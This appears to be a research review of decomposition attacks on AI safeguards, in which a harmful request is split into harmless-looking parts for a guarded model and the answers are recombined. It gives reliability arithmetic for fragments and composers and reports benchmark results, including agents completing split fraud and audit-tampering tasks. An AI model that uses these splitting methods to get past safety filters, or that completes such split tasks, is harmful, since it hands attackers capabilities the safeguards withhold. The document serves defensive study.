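# Whether AI agents can replace the human skill of reassembling a split-up harmful task

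## Why putting the answers back together has limited attackers

In a decomposition attack, someone gets help with a harmful task from an AI model, usually a large language model, that would refuse a direct request. The attacker splits the task into parts that each look harmless, gets the parts answered separately, and combines the answers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Most of these safeguards judge one request or one conversation at a time, so they may allow a dozen ordinary questions asked on separate occasions even if they would block a request for the whole task.

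People can also hide a harmful task from other people by splitting it up. Suppose a customer wants a machine that no workshop would knowingly build. The customer orders a frame from one workshop, a motor from another and a control board from a third, and shows none of them the full drawings. Each order is routine. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, in which someone building a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, then uses all the answers in one machine. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) cites a much earlier example from fiction, a loophole that Isaac Asimov described in his own laws of robotics. Several robots that may not harm humans can together poison someone, because each carries out a step that looks innocent.

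An attacker who splits a harmful task into separate questions still has to put the answers back together. This takes skill that the answers themselves don't provide, and lacking it has held back attackers who have plenty of information but little expertise. AI systems can now plan long tasks, delegate pieces of work and assemble the results, so it is no longer clear that attackers need this skill themselves.

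### Three jobs, one of them easy to underrate

The attack has three steps: planning the split, getting the parts answered, and *recomposition*, which means combining the separate answers, or *fragments*, into one working result. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assign each step to a separate component. A decomposer writes the sub-tasks, a target model answers them, and a composer reasons from the answers to a final result. Liao and colleagues note that the composer can be a second language model or a person.

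Most things go wrong during recomposition, although in a diagram it looks like pasting text together. An attacker reassembling a split-up task is like a customer building a machine from parts made by separate suppliers. The frame may have holes for a motor of another size, or two suppliers may have assumed different voltages, each correct by its own drawing. The coupling between motor and axle may be missing because the customer didn't know to order one. The finished machine may run on the bench but shake itself apart on a real floor. To fix these problems, the customer has to notice what is missing, decide which of two conflicting drawings to trust, adapt the parts to the place where they will run, and trace faults to their source. Each of these requires an understanding of the whole machine, which the suppliers never had and so couldn't pass on.

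Glukhov and colleagues put the point in a formula in 2023. Any complex text *w*, they argue, consists of simpler expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that joins them:

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ})

A filter can inspect every expression *e* but not the structure *S*, because the user requests each expression in a fresh conversation and keeps the structure private. Their example is a piece of malicious software whose individual functions all have honest uses. But someone has to know *S* and which pieces to ask for, and they concede that this can be a strong assumption about the attacker. As the parts get smaller, more of the answer lies in the structure. In the extreme case, any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but a person who can put them in the right order to spell out a forbidden text must already have the text.

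Attackers who can obtain fragments but cannot integrate them face a limit called the *recomposition bottleneck*. Biology is the field with the longest experience of a similar limit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, distinguishes access to information from operational skill. It says AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to access, but tacit knowledge (know-how people learn by doing and seldom manage to write down) and experimental skill remain significant barriers. The review also cites a dissenting analysis, according to which these barriers are overstated.

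The dissenters have a good case when the work is done entirely at a computer. The review cites a result in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of such tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that models may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. It lists experimental design and protocol troubleshooting, which is a form of recomposition, among the things that people with little experience can now do. The review expects the gain to be much smaller at a laboratory bench. It also suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If so, the user still has to supply some skill in integration.

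### The usual threat model

Researchers mostly study an attacker who uses two models. A *guarded model* has training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests, and an *unguarded model* does not refuse. The unguarded model is usually an *open-weight model*, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, with its safety training removed. In the standard set-up, the attacker runs a weaker unguarded model on private hardware and has ordinary customer access to a stronger guarded one. The guarded model could do the hard harmful tasks that the unguarded model attempts but fails at, but it refuses them.

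Brown and colleagues defend this account on the grounds that open-weight models have historically trailed the best proprietary ones by at least six months, and that modest further training is enough to remove their safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. This lag makes the combination worthwhile for an attacker, and it is also the part of the account most likely to change.

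Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, explain why an attacker can do better with two models than with one. They observe that many malicious tasks mix parts that are hard but benign with parts that are easy but malicious. The attacker sends the hard, benign parts to a guarded model and the easy, malicious parts to an unguarded one. The guarded model never produces a harmful output, so the attacker doesn't have to break its safeguards. Jones and colleagues add that this only helps an attacker who is limited in some way. An expert who could produce the harmful result unaided gains nothing, while an attacker who needs the work automated or wants something beyond human ability does gain.

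Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a guide for people building ordinary applications, describes a central model that analyses a task, decides on the subtasks, delegates them and combines the results. Software developers call this central model the *orchestrator* and each model that carries out an assigned part a *worker*. The *scaffold* is the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts and the ability to call other models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculator as the simplest example of what a scaffold can add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses *AI agent* to mean a system that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, and that may delegate some of them to other agents.

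A legitimate business would normally make its best model the orchestrator, but an attacker in the standard threat model can't. The orchestrator must know the harmful goal, so it has to be the unguarded model, while the more capable guarded model serves as a worker. The weaker model therefore has to put the answers back together. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues also treat the weak model as a cheap and imperfect substitute for a person without expertise, and they use one too weak to know the answers already. Results obtained with a small model in this role may not hold once the attacker has a model that is better at combining the answers.

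### Measuring the gain

The standard measure of what the attacker gets out of the guarded model is *uplift*. Brown and colleagues define it, for a set of harmful tasks *T*, as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

where *r*_attack is the share of the tasks that the attack completes correctly and *r*_weak is the share that the weak unguarded model completes by itself. Say a test contains 100 tasks. The unguarded model alone completes 12 of them. With fragments from the guarded model it completes 47. The uplift is 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. On an easier test the same model might complete 80 tasks alone and 84 with help. The attacker succeeds far more often there, and the uplift is only 4 points, because the guarded model has contributed almost nothing. For this reason Brown and colleagues insist on tasks that weak models fail, that guarded models refuse, and that a strong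 model without safeguards can answer.

The baseline can also be a person. In an uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and how well people perform it with, for instance, only the internet.

Uplift is a single number for the whole chain, and it does not reveal which link is holding the attacker back. A low figure may mean that the guarded model gave poor fragments or that the composer wasted good ones. A theorem by Liao and colleagues helps to pull the two apart. They fix a composer and write *R* for the probability that it produces a forbidden result from the answers of a given model. *R*\* is the same probability when the answers come from an idealised reference, roughly what training would reach with unlimited data and a large enough model. For *k* questions,

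|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

where Δ now stands for the model's average excess loss, a measure of how far its answers still depart from the reference. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.004, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* closes in on *R*\*.

Liao and colleagues use the theorem to argue that larger worker models can raise the risk. The theorem also implies a limit on recomposition, because the same composer appears on both sides. If that composer would fail nine times in ten even with reference-quality fragments, then continually improving the workers brings the attacker's success rate only to one in ten, and raising it further requires a better composer.

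### Handing the assembly to a model

In the 2023 paper, a knowledgeable human put the answers back together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "decomposition attack" and automated every step except choosing the goal. A small open-weight model received a forbidden question, wrote sub-questions, sent them to a larger model behind a safety filter, recorded the relevant part of each reply, and used that record to answer the original question.

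They also defined success differently. In a jailbreak, the better-known kind of attack, the attacker tries to force one forbidden output from the guarded model and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary", in their term, only wants to know more than before. So they measured the small model's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange (*p*₀) and after it (*p*₁), and scored the leaked information as *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀). Because the score is weighted by *p*₁, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98 and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% only about 0.02, though both are ninefold. This fits, since an attacker who is 0.9% sure has learned nothing useful.

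The test used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. On the biology questions, the decomposition attack scored 0.95 with one small model as attacker and 0.59 with another, while an automated jailbreak scored 0.43 and 0.28. The decomposition attack also scored higher on chemistry, but the difference was statistically clear for only one of the two attackers. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a provider who guarantees a cap on leaks of harmful information must give up some usefulness to honest users, because the same facts are useful to both them and attackers.

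This is strong evidence that dangerous knowledge passes through answers that look safe, but only weak evidence about recomposition, because the small model just had to pick one option from a short list. It didn't have to discover a missing part or fit anything to a real setting.

Jones and colleagues asked for finished products instead, such as working code. In their manual version, a person decides in advance how to divide the task. In the automated version, the weak model proposes related but harmless tasks, the strong, guarded model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as a guide when it attempts the original task. This combination succeeded more often than either model alone. They called their results a lower bound and expected a weak model to do better if it worked as an agent that called the strong model repeatedly, or if it was trained to exploit the strong model.

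Between 2023 and 2024, the composer in the literature changed from a human expert to a small and rather poor language model. Real attackers also split up their work, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and that Brown and colleagues cite, and they have better models to choose from than researchers had in 2024. In a 2023 figure caption, Glukhov and colleagues had already acknowledged that a user might get the structure for joining the answers from the guarded model itself. This leaves open who or what now supplies the integration skill.

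## How reliable each part must be before the whole works

A person or model reassembling the task has to work with fragments that are sometimes wrong. A short calculation shows how reliable both the fragments and the reassembly must be for the result to work often enough to give an attacker real help.

Suppose a task needs *n* fragments and each is correct with probability *p*. Let *q* be the probability that the composer turns a full set of correct fragments into a working result. If a single wrong fragment ruins the result, and errors in different fragments are independent, then

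P(success) = *p*ⁿ × *q*

If a worker gets each of ten fragments right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the composer then succeeds 25% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration), the attacker gets a working result about 9% of the time, despite the worker's 90% reliability on each fragment.

The same arithmetic gives the longest task a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with an overall success rate of *s*. For a success rate of one half, an accuracy of 0.9 allows six or seven steps, 0.99 allows 69, and 0.999 allows almost 700. Improving from 90% to 99% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the gain may look modest on a test of single questions.

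### Catching wrong fragments

The attacker doesn't have to accept every fragment. A *checker* is any test, program, experiment or model that indicates whether a fragment or a finished result is correct. Suppose a checker catches a wrong fragment with probability *d* and never rejects a right one, and the attacker can ask again after each rejection. With *d* at 0.8, consider 1,000 fragments from the same worker as before. The 900 right ones all pass. Of the 100 wrong ones, the checker stops 80 and lets 20 through. So 900 of the 920 accepted fragments are correct, or about 0.978. In general, an accepted fragment is correct with probability

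*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The probability that ten accepted fragments are all correct then rises from 0.35 to 0.978¹⁰, or about 0.80. The attacker needs only about eleven requests on average to get ten accepted fragments.

A checker helps less when the worker is often wrong. If only half of the fragments are correct, each one the same checker accepts has a 0.83 probability of being correct, and the probability that ten accepted fragments are all correct is only 0.16.

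Real checkers also reject some correct answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula that allows for this. Let *τ* be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. After up to *N* attempts, the probability of ending with a correct accepted answer is

*S*ₙ = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *a* = *τp* and *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

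The first factor is the probability that an output the checker accepts is correct, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above it. The second is the probability that the checker accepts at least one output. With *τ* = 1, *f* = 1 − *d* and unlimited attempts, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

With only one attempt, the expression reduces to *τp*. A checker then can't improve the result, and it makes the result worse if it raises false alarms. Iyengar found this with AI agents that repair real software bugs. When each agent had one attempt, using a model to check its repairs cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good repairs and the agent could not try again. With retries, false alarms mostly add time. If the checker in the worked example also rejected a fifth of the right fragments, the ten-fragment figure would fall from 0.80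 to 0.76 and the attacker would need 13 or 14 requests instead of 11.

### The limit set by integration

Checking fragments does not improve *q*, the composer's chance of success. With ten checked fragments and a composer that succeeds one time in four, the overall chance of success is 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.20. Perfect fragments would raise it only to 0.25. Better fragments alone therefore cannot remove the recomposition bottleneck, as the theorem by Liao and colleagues also implied.

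Risk analysts use this structure for whole attacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the probabilities of success at each stage an attacker must get through. They note that even very large gains at stages where information was the obstacle may barely raise the overall probability while other stages remain unlikely to succeed. They also warn that multiplying underestimates the attacker's chances when there is more than one way through a stage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the standard formula P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) for the probability that at least one of two independent routes, A and B, succeeds. Two unrelated ways of assembling the same fragments, each with a one-in-four chance of working, would give the attacker a 44% chance that at least one works,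 though the attacker would still have to find out which.

### Testing the finished result

A test of the whole result lets an attacker benefit from repeated attempts. The process above works 20% of the time. If the attacker runs it ten times independently, at least one run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. On average, two of the ten results work, but without a test the attacker can't tell which, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back down to 0.20.

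The test must rarely accept wrong results. If it passes one wrong result in ten, Iyengar's formula gives a success probability of 0.69 after ten runs instead of 0.89, and more runs can never raise it above 0.71. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that false acceptances limit what repeated attempts can achieve, whatever the computing budget. When they counted the harm of accepting a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

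The table compares several improvements to the same starting point: ten fragments, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.25 and no checks.

| Change | Chance of a working result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Fragments correct 95% of the time | 0.15 |
| Composer twice as good (*q* = 0.5) | 0.17 |
| Fragment checker (*d* = 0.8) | 0.20 |
| Perfect fragments | 0.25 |
| Fragment checker and *q* = 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Ten independent runs and a reliable final test | 0.60 |
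| Fragment checker, ten independent runs and a reliable final test | 0.89 |

If the composer succeeds one time in four, only the final test raises the attacker's chance of success above 0.25. The test allows the composer to fail nine times without spoiling the outcome, even though the composer is no more skilled.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Running an agent ten times helps much less if every run fails for the same reason. Iyengar describes a small model that solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The model's measured success rates on each problem imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems however often it tried. Longer tasks show the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by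 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, all the runs of a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

At the extreme, a 20% success rate could mean that a model always succeeds at one task in five and never at the others, so ten runs on each task would be no better than one. Recomposition looks vulnerable to this, since a composer that doesn't know a certain part is needed will probably leave it out every time.

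Shared errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. If mistakes cluster in a few runs, more runs have none, and the whole succeeds more often than *p*ⁿ implies. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each phase of an attack on a company network and got 0.084, but in tests on a simulated network a model completed the full chain in six runs out of ten. They left the sevenfold difference as an open question, and it may simply mean that the phase estimates were too low, not that errors clustered. Murray and colleagues account for dependence by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps are dependent, whereas multiplying separately measured average success rates is valid only if the steps are independent.

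Correlated errors also limit voting, a common substitute for a checker. If the attacker asks for each fragment three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 0.9 to 0.972 if the errors were independent, and ten fragments would all be correct about 75% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of over a million steps without a mistake by voting on each step. This worked because the errors at any one step were mostly unrelated. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight models acting as judges. Asking nine times instead of once made almost no difference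 on those problems, though it raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of hard science questions.

*d* also varies with the model whose work is being checked. Iyengar measured what share of the wrong programs written by 17 models passed the standard tests for programming problems. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for the far stronger GPT-4o. So an attacker who switches to a better worker gets fewer wrong fragments, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. For checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, Iyengar could remove this effect by resetting the pass mark for each model.

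Some tasks do not divide into separate parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents on six sets of tasks, giving both the same computing budget. Financial analysis splits naturally into separate inquiries, and teams under an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each move depends on the last, every type of team did worse than the single agent. The worst result, 70% lower, came from teams whose outputs were joined without any comparison. An honest user can leave such a task whole, but an attacker who depends on a guarded model has to split it because the model would refuse the whole task.

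The plan may also be wrong, in which case every fragment can pass its check and the result still fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the typical run, the error entered when less than a fifth of the work was done. In 56 runs it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so returning to an earlier point would only have repeated it. A language model did the tracing and no human checked a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain. If an attacker's plan is flawed, retrying the integration is useless until the orchestrator makes a new plan, and only a test of the finished result is likely to show that a new plan is needed.

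### Which gains in capability help most

Four abilities determine how reliable the whole is: accuracy on each part, integration, error detection and keeping track of a long task. How much each one helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. Perfecting one factor in the formula multiplies the chance of success by at most 1 divided by that factor's current value, so improving the smallest factor can help the most.

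Accuracy on each part matters most when a task has many parts and the attacker can't check them. In the unchecked example, increasing *p* from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the overall chance of success by 12%, because all ten parts improve. Increasing *q* from 0.25 to 0.26 raises it by 4%. Once a checker and retries have brought the chance of getting all ten parts right to 0.80, perfect parts could raise the overall chance by only another quarter, while a perfect composer would quadruple it.

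The attacker in the usual threat model is in that second position, with good fragments and a weak composer, so better integration should help more than better workers. The formula probably understates the benefit because it assumes that one wrong fragment ruins everything, while recomposition includes finding and repairing wrong fragments. A composer that repaired half of them would raise the chance of ten usable fragments from 0.35 to 0.60, even if *q* stayed the same.

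Error detection helps most when attempts are easy to repeat and the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. It helps little if the attacker gets only one try or the model always makes the same mistake. How easily an attacker can test a result varies greatly between fields. Current systems also often fail to use good evidence of their mistakes. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. An orchestrator therefore has to notice an error, find its source and change whatever it built on the mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) suggests that finding the source gets harder as tasks grow, since models' ability to locate the first error fell more in long runs than their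 ability to judge single steps.

Keeping track of the task matters most when there are many parts or when later parts depend on earlier ones. The formula holds *p* constant, but accuracy can decline as the work goes on. If a model begins at 0.99 and loses one percentage point with each part, its probability of completing ten parts is 0.57, compared with 0.90 if it holds steady. Sinha and colleagues observed such a decline when models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best open-weight model in this test failed more than half the time within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models were just as prone to this, while models that reason at length before answering were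 not. In a decomposition attack, each worker can avoid the problem by answering in a fresh conversation, but the orchestrator has to carry the record of the whole task.

AI models can complete long tasks occasionally well before they can complete them reliably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. The length of task that models could handle was then doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would take roughly 14 to 18 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

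Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it stays constant, which would make the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time only about three times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same apparent fall. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish the two explanations. In one release of METR's data, these runs are evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

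*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the evidence does not support the assumption that independent errors compound steadily, though it treats the assumption as a useful starting point. Long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An attacker who can test the finished result and start again can tolerate this, because they lose only the time and money spent on a derailed run. A high average success rate is much less useful to an attacker who has only one attempt or can't tell a derailed run from a good one.

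## Tests in which a model both splits the task and combines the answers

Experiments on decomposition attacks usually measure the success rate of the whole chain rather than *q*, the composer's chance of turning correct fragments into a working result. How much an experiment shows about integration therefore depends on what the composer had to do.

### Code written by pairs of models

Jones and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2024, with models far weaker than today's. In the manual version, the attacker wanted a program that did a specified job but contained a specified security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, making 300 tasks. A person designed one way to split the tasks and used it for all 300. A guarded model wrote a program without the flaw, and a weaker model then edited the flaw into it.

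Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded on 2.0% of the tasks when it wrote the flawed program in one go and on 3.3% when it carried out both steps itself. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none because it refused every request. Together, the two models succeeded on 42.7%. Almost all of the gain came from using the second model, since splitting the work without it raised Llama's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

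Jones and colleagues concluded that success rises with the strength of both models, but in their figures the choice of weaker model mattered much more than the choice of guarded model. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest guarded model, and on 42.7% with Opus, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. When Opus was the guarded model and the weaker model varied, the rate ranged from 4.0% to 49.7%. Size accounts for little of that range. Llama 2 13B did worst largely because it refused about 84% of the editing requests. Mixtral 8x7B is larger than Mistral 7B, from the same company, and did about as well alone (25.3% against 24.3%), but with Opus it succeeded on only 31.3% of tasks, while Mistral succeeded on 49.7%. A model's solo success rate was a poor predictor of how well it used another model's work.

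This also required very little recomposition. The weaker model received one complete program and had to make one change to it, so no fragments could be missing or conflict with each other.

The automated version required the weaker model to do more. Each of the 130 tasks was to write a single hacking script. The weaker model had to choose three related harmless tasks for the guarded model, work out which parts of the solutions were relevant, and write the script itself. Working alone, Mixtral succeeded on 10.8% of the hacking tasks. It succeeded on 8.5% when it solved its own related tasks and on 21.5% when it used solutions from Opus. Mistral 7B's success rate never exceeded 6.2%.

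The fall from 43% to 22% may not be due to removing the human planner, because the two versions used different tasks and Llama 2 was left out of the automated one, where the solutions were too long for it to process. Of the two models tested in both versions, Mixtral's best uplift rose from 6 percentage points with the human's split to almost 11 with its own, while Mistral 7B's fell from 25 to 4.

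All these success rates depend on GPT-4, which graded the programs by reading them. Having experts grade 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without a model's help. They argue that grading errors would affect single models and pairs alike, because the same weaker model writes the final program either way. This reasonably supports the comparison, but the 43% figure could still be wrong. Faults in an assembled program often appear only when it runs, so a grader that only reads the code may miss the mistakes that recomposition produces.

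In one experiment, the attacker wanted explicit images that a guarded image model would refuse to make. The researchers graded the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each one. For scenes in unrealistic settings, neither model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, while the two together succeeded 30%. The advantage of pairs over single models therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

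### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues objected that strong guarded models would directly answer many of the tasks in earlier tests, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. They built a set of multiple-choice questions that weak models fail and guarded models refuse. Its main purpose is to compare attacks and ways of monitoring for them.

GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing test of hazardous biology to make them more harmful, producing 4,800 candidates. Three strong models that were willing to answer then attempted each one, and the researchers kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they kept only those that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four out of five runs. This left 50 questions, about 1% of the candidates.

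The first filter is the least reliable because its answer key came from agreement among three models, not from a biologist. Different models often make the same mistakes, so some of the 50 answers may be wrong. Most are probably right, though, because ten models' ranking on these questions closely matched their ranking on established biology tests (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the original questions).

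The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote the sub-questions, sent them to a guarded model and used the replies to choose an answer to the original question. In a second version, the researchers further trained the model that wrote the sub-questions on 700 harmless examples and let it write more of them, while an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B still combined the answers. The table gives the share of the 50 questions answered correctly with five of the seven guarded models.

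| Guarded model | Asked directly | Through splitting | With the trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what the attacker gained. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused nearly everything and refusals counted as wrong answers. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it answered its own sub-questions without help from a guarded model, so GPT-5 contributed about 20 percentage points.

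Even so, GPT-5 contributed them while answering only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so the composer often had about half the material it requested. The quality of the split also mattered. With o3 as the guarded model, the second version raised the score by almost 17 points, although the composer was no better. The trained splitter brought no gain when Qwen2.5-7B also supplied the answers, which suggests that training had taught it to ask better questions but had not taught it any biology.

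The gains were smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them in the first place. The gains were also generally smaller when the attacker was a stronger open-weight model.

### Why multiple choice needs so little integration

In Glukhov and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the composer only has to pick from a short list, and one relevant fact may be enough to identify the answer. Partial knowledge also raises the score. A composer that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would average 50%, about what Qwen2.5-7B scored with GPT-5's help.

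Missing answers merely lower a score on multiple-choice questions, but they would leave most working plans unfinished. Suppose a plan needs six answers, and a guarded model supplies each with probability 0.483, the rate at which GPT-5 answered sub-questions. If refusals are independent, the attacker gets all six only 0.483⁶, or about 1.3%, of the time. The real figure would be higher because the attacker could ask again. Even a full set of answers would have to fit together and suit the place where the attacker meant to use them.

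Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question produced less accurate answers than asking it directly. They used questions from the original, milder test, which GPT-4.1 was willing to answer. GPT-4.1 either saw the whole question or answered sub-questions from Mixtral 8x22B, which then combined the replies. An attacker would therefore have reason to split a question only when the model refuses to answer it whole.

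The result also shows that the benefit of splitting refused questions comes from what the guarded model's answers contain, not from the extra computation that splitting uses. Models often do better with more computation, but if that were the reason here, splitting should have helped with the milder questions too.

Recomposition probably caused some of the lost accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much. Mixtral may have asked the wrong sub-questions, GPT-4.1 may have answered less well without the context, or Mixtral may have combined good answers badly. Having GPT-4.1 combine the answers to the same sub-questions would have shown how much accuracy was lost because Mixtral is a weaker composer. The total loss would probably be larger if the task were to produce a plan, because the composer would have more to do.

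In one of Jones and colleagues' tests, splitting the task helped even without a second model. Mistral 7B had to write posts that would turn a user against a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the user's reaction. Its success rate rose from 47% to 68% when it first worked through related harmless tasks by itself, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised it only to 72%. When the same posts had to work on two users at once, Mistral had to reconcile two sets of opinions, and its success rate was 18% at first, 25% with the related tasks and 34% with Opus. Opus added more in the two-user case, which suggests that a stronger model helps more when the weaker one has more to integrate, though simulated reactions are weak evidence about real people.

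Liao and colleagues let the composer write freely instead of choosing from a list. A 14-billion-parameter model without safety training turned each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and wrote a combined answer from the replies. The test varied only the model that answered the questions. Four other language models then compared the combined answers in pairs and picked the one they judged more helpful in practice.

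Within two families of open-weight models, answers from larger models often led to more useful results, so even a modest composer can pass on some of the improvement in the answers it combines. The composer could also use incomplete answers. GPT-5.2 refused only 2% of the questions outright but partially refused another 19%, and results built from its replies still compared well with the rest. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, leaving the composer with little to use, and its results ranked lower.

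Comparing answers in pairs can't show whether either would work, because the judge still picks one when both plans are useless. Agreement was also poor between some pairs of judges. Liao and colleagues say that experts would have to review the answers before anyone could draw conclusions about real harm.

### When files and databases hold the parts together

Agents also make recomposition easier because they can act on a computer system as well as answer questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat service. The tasks include tampering with audit records and committing financial fraud. The researchers generated them from 101 outlines they wrote by hand, each a chart of steps that depend on one another.

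GPT-4o split each task into parts, six on average and nine at most. Three safety filters, each shown one part at a time, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Agents then received either the whole task or its parts in order. In the split version, the researchers cleared the conversation after every part, so the agent had no memory of earlier parts.

A task counted as complete only if it passed every check on the final state of the system, such as whether a certain row had appeared in a database. In the table, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined at least one part.

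| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

These completion rates are much higher than Mixtral's 21.5% on hacking scripts, partly because the models are better and partly because no model in DecompBench has to read six answers and merge them into one. Each part of a harmful task changes a company's files or databases, and the next part builds on that change. Harmless work can be split the same way. If an office manager asks one agent on Monday to add a new customer to a database, another agent can send that customer an invoice on Tuesday without seeing Monday's conversation,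 because the record is already there. The finished result is the state of the system after the last part, so very little text needs recombining.

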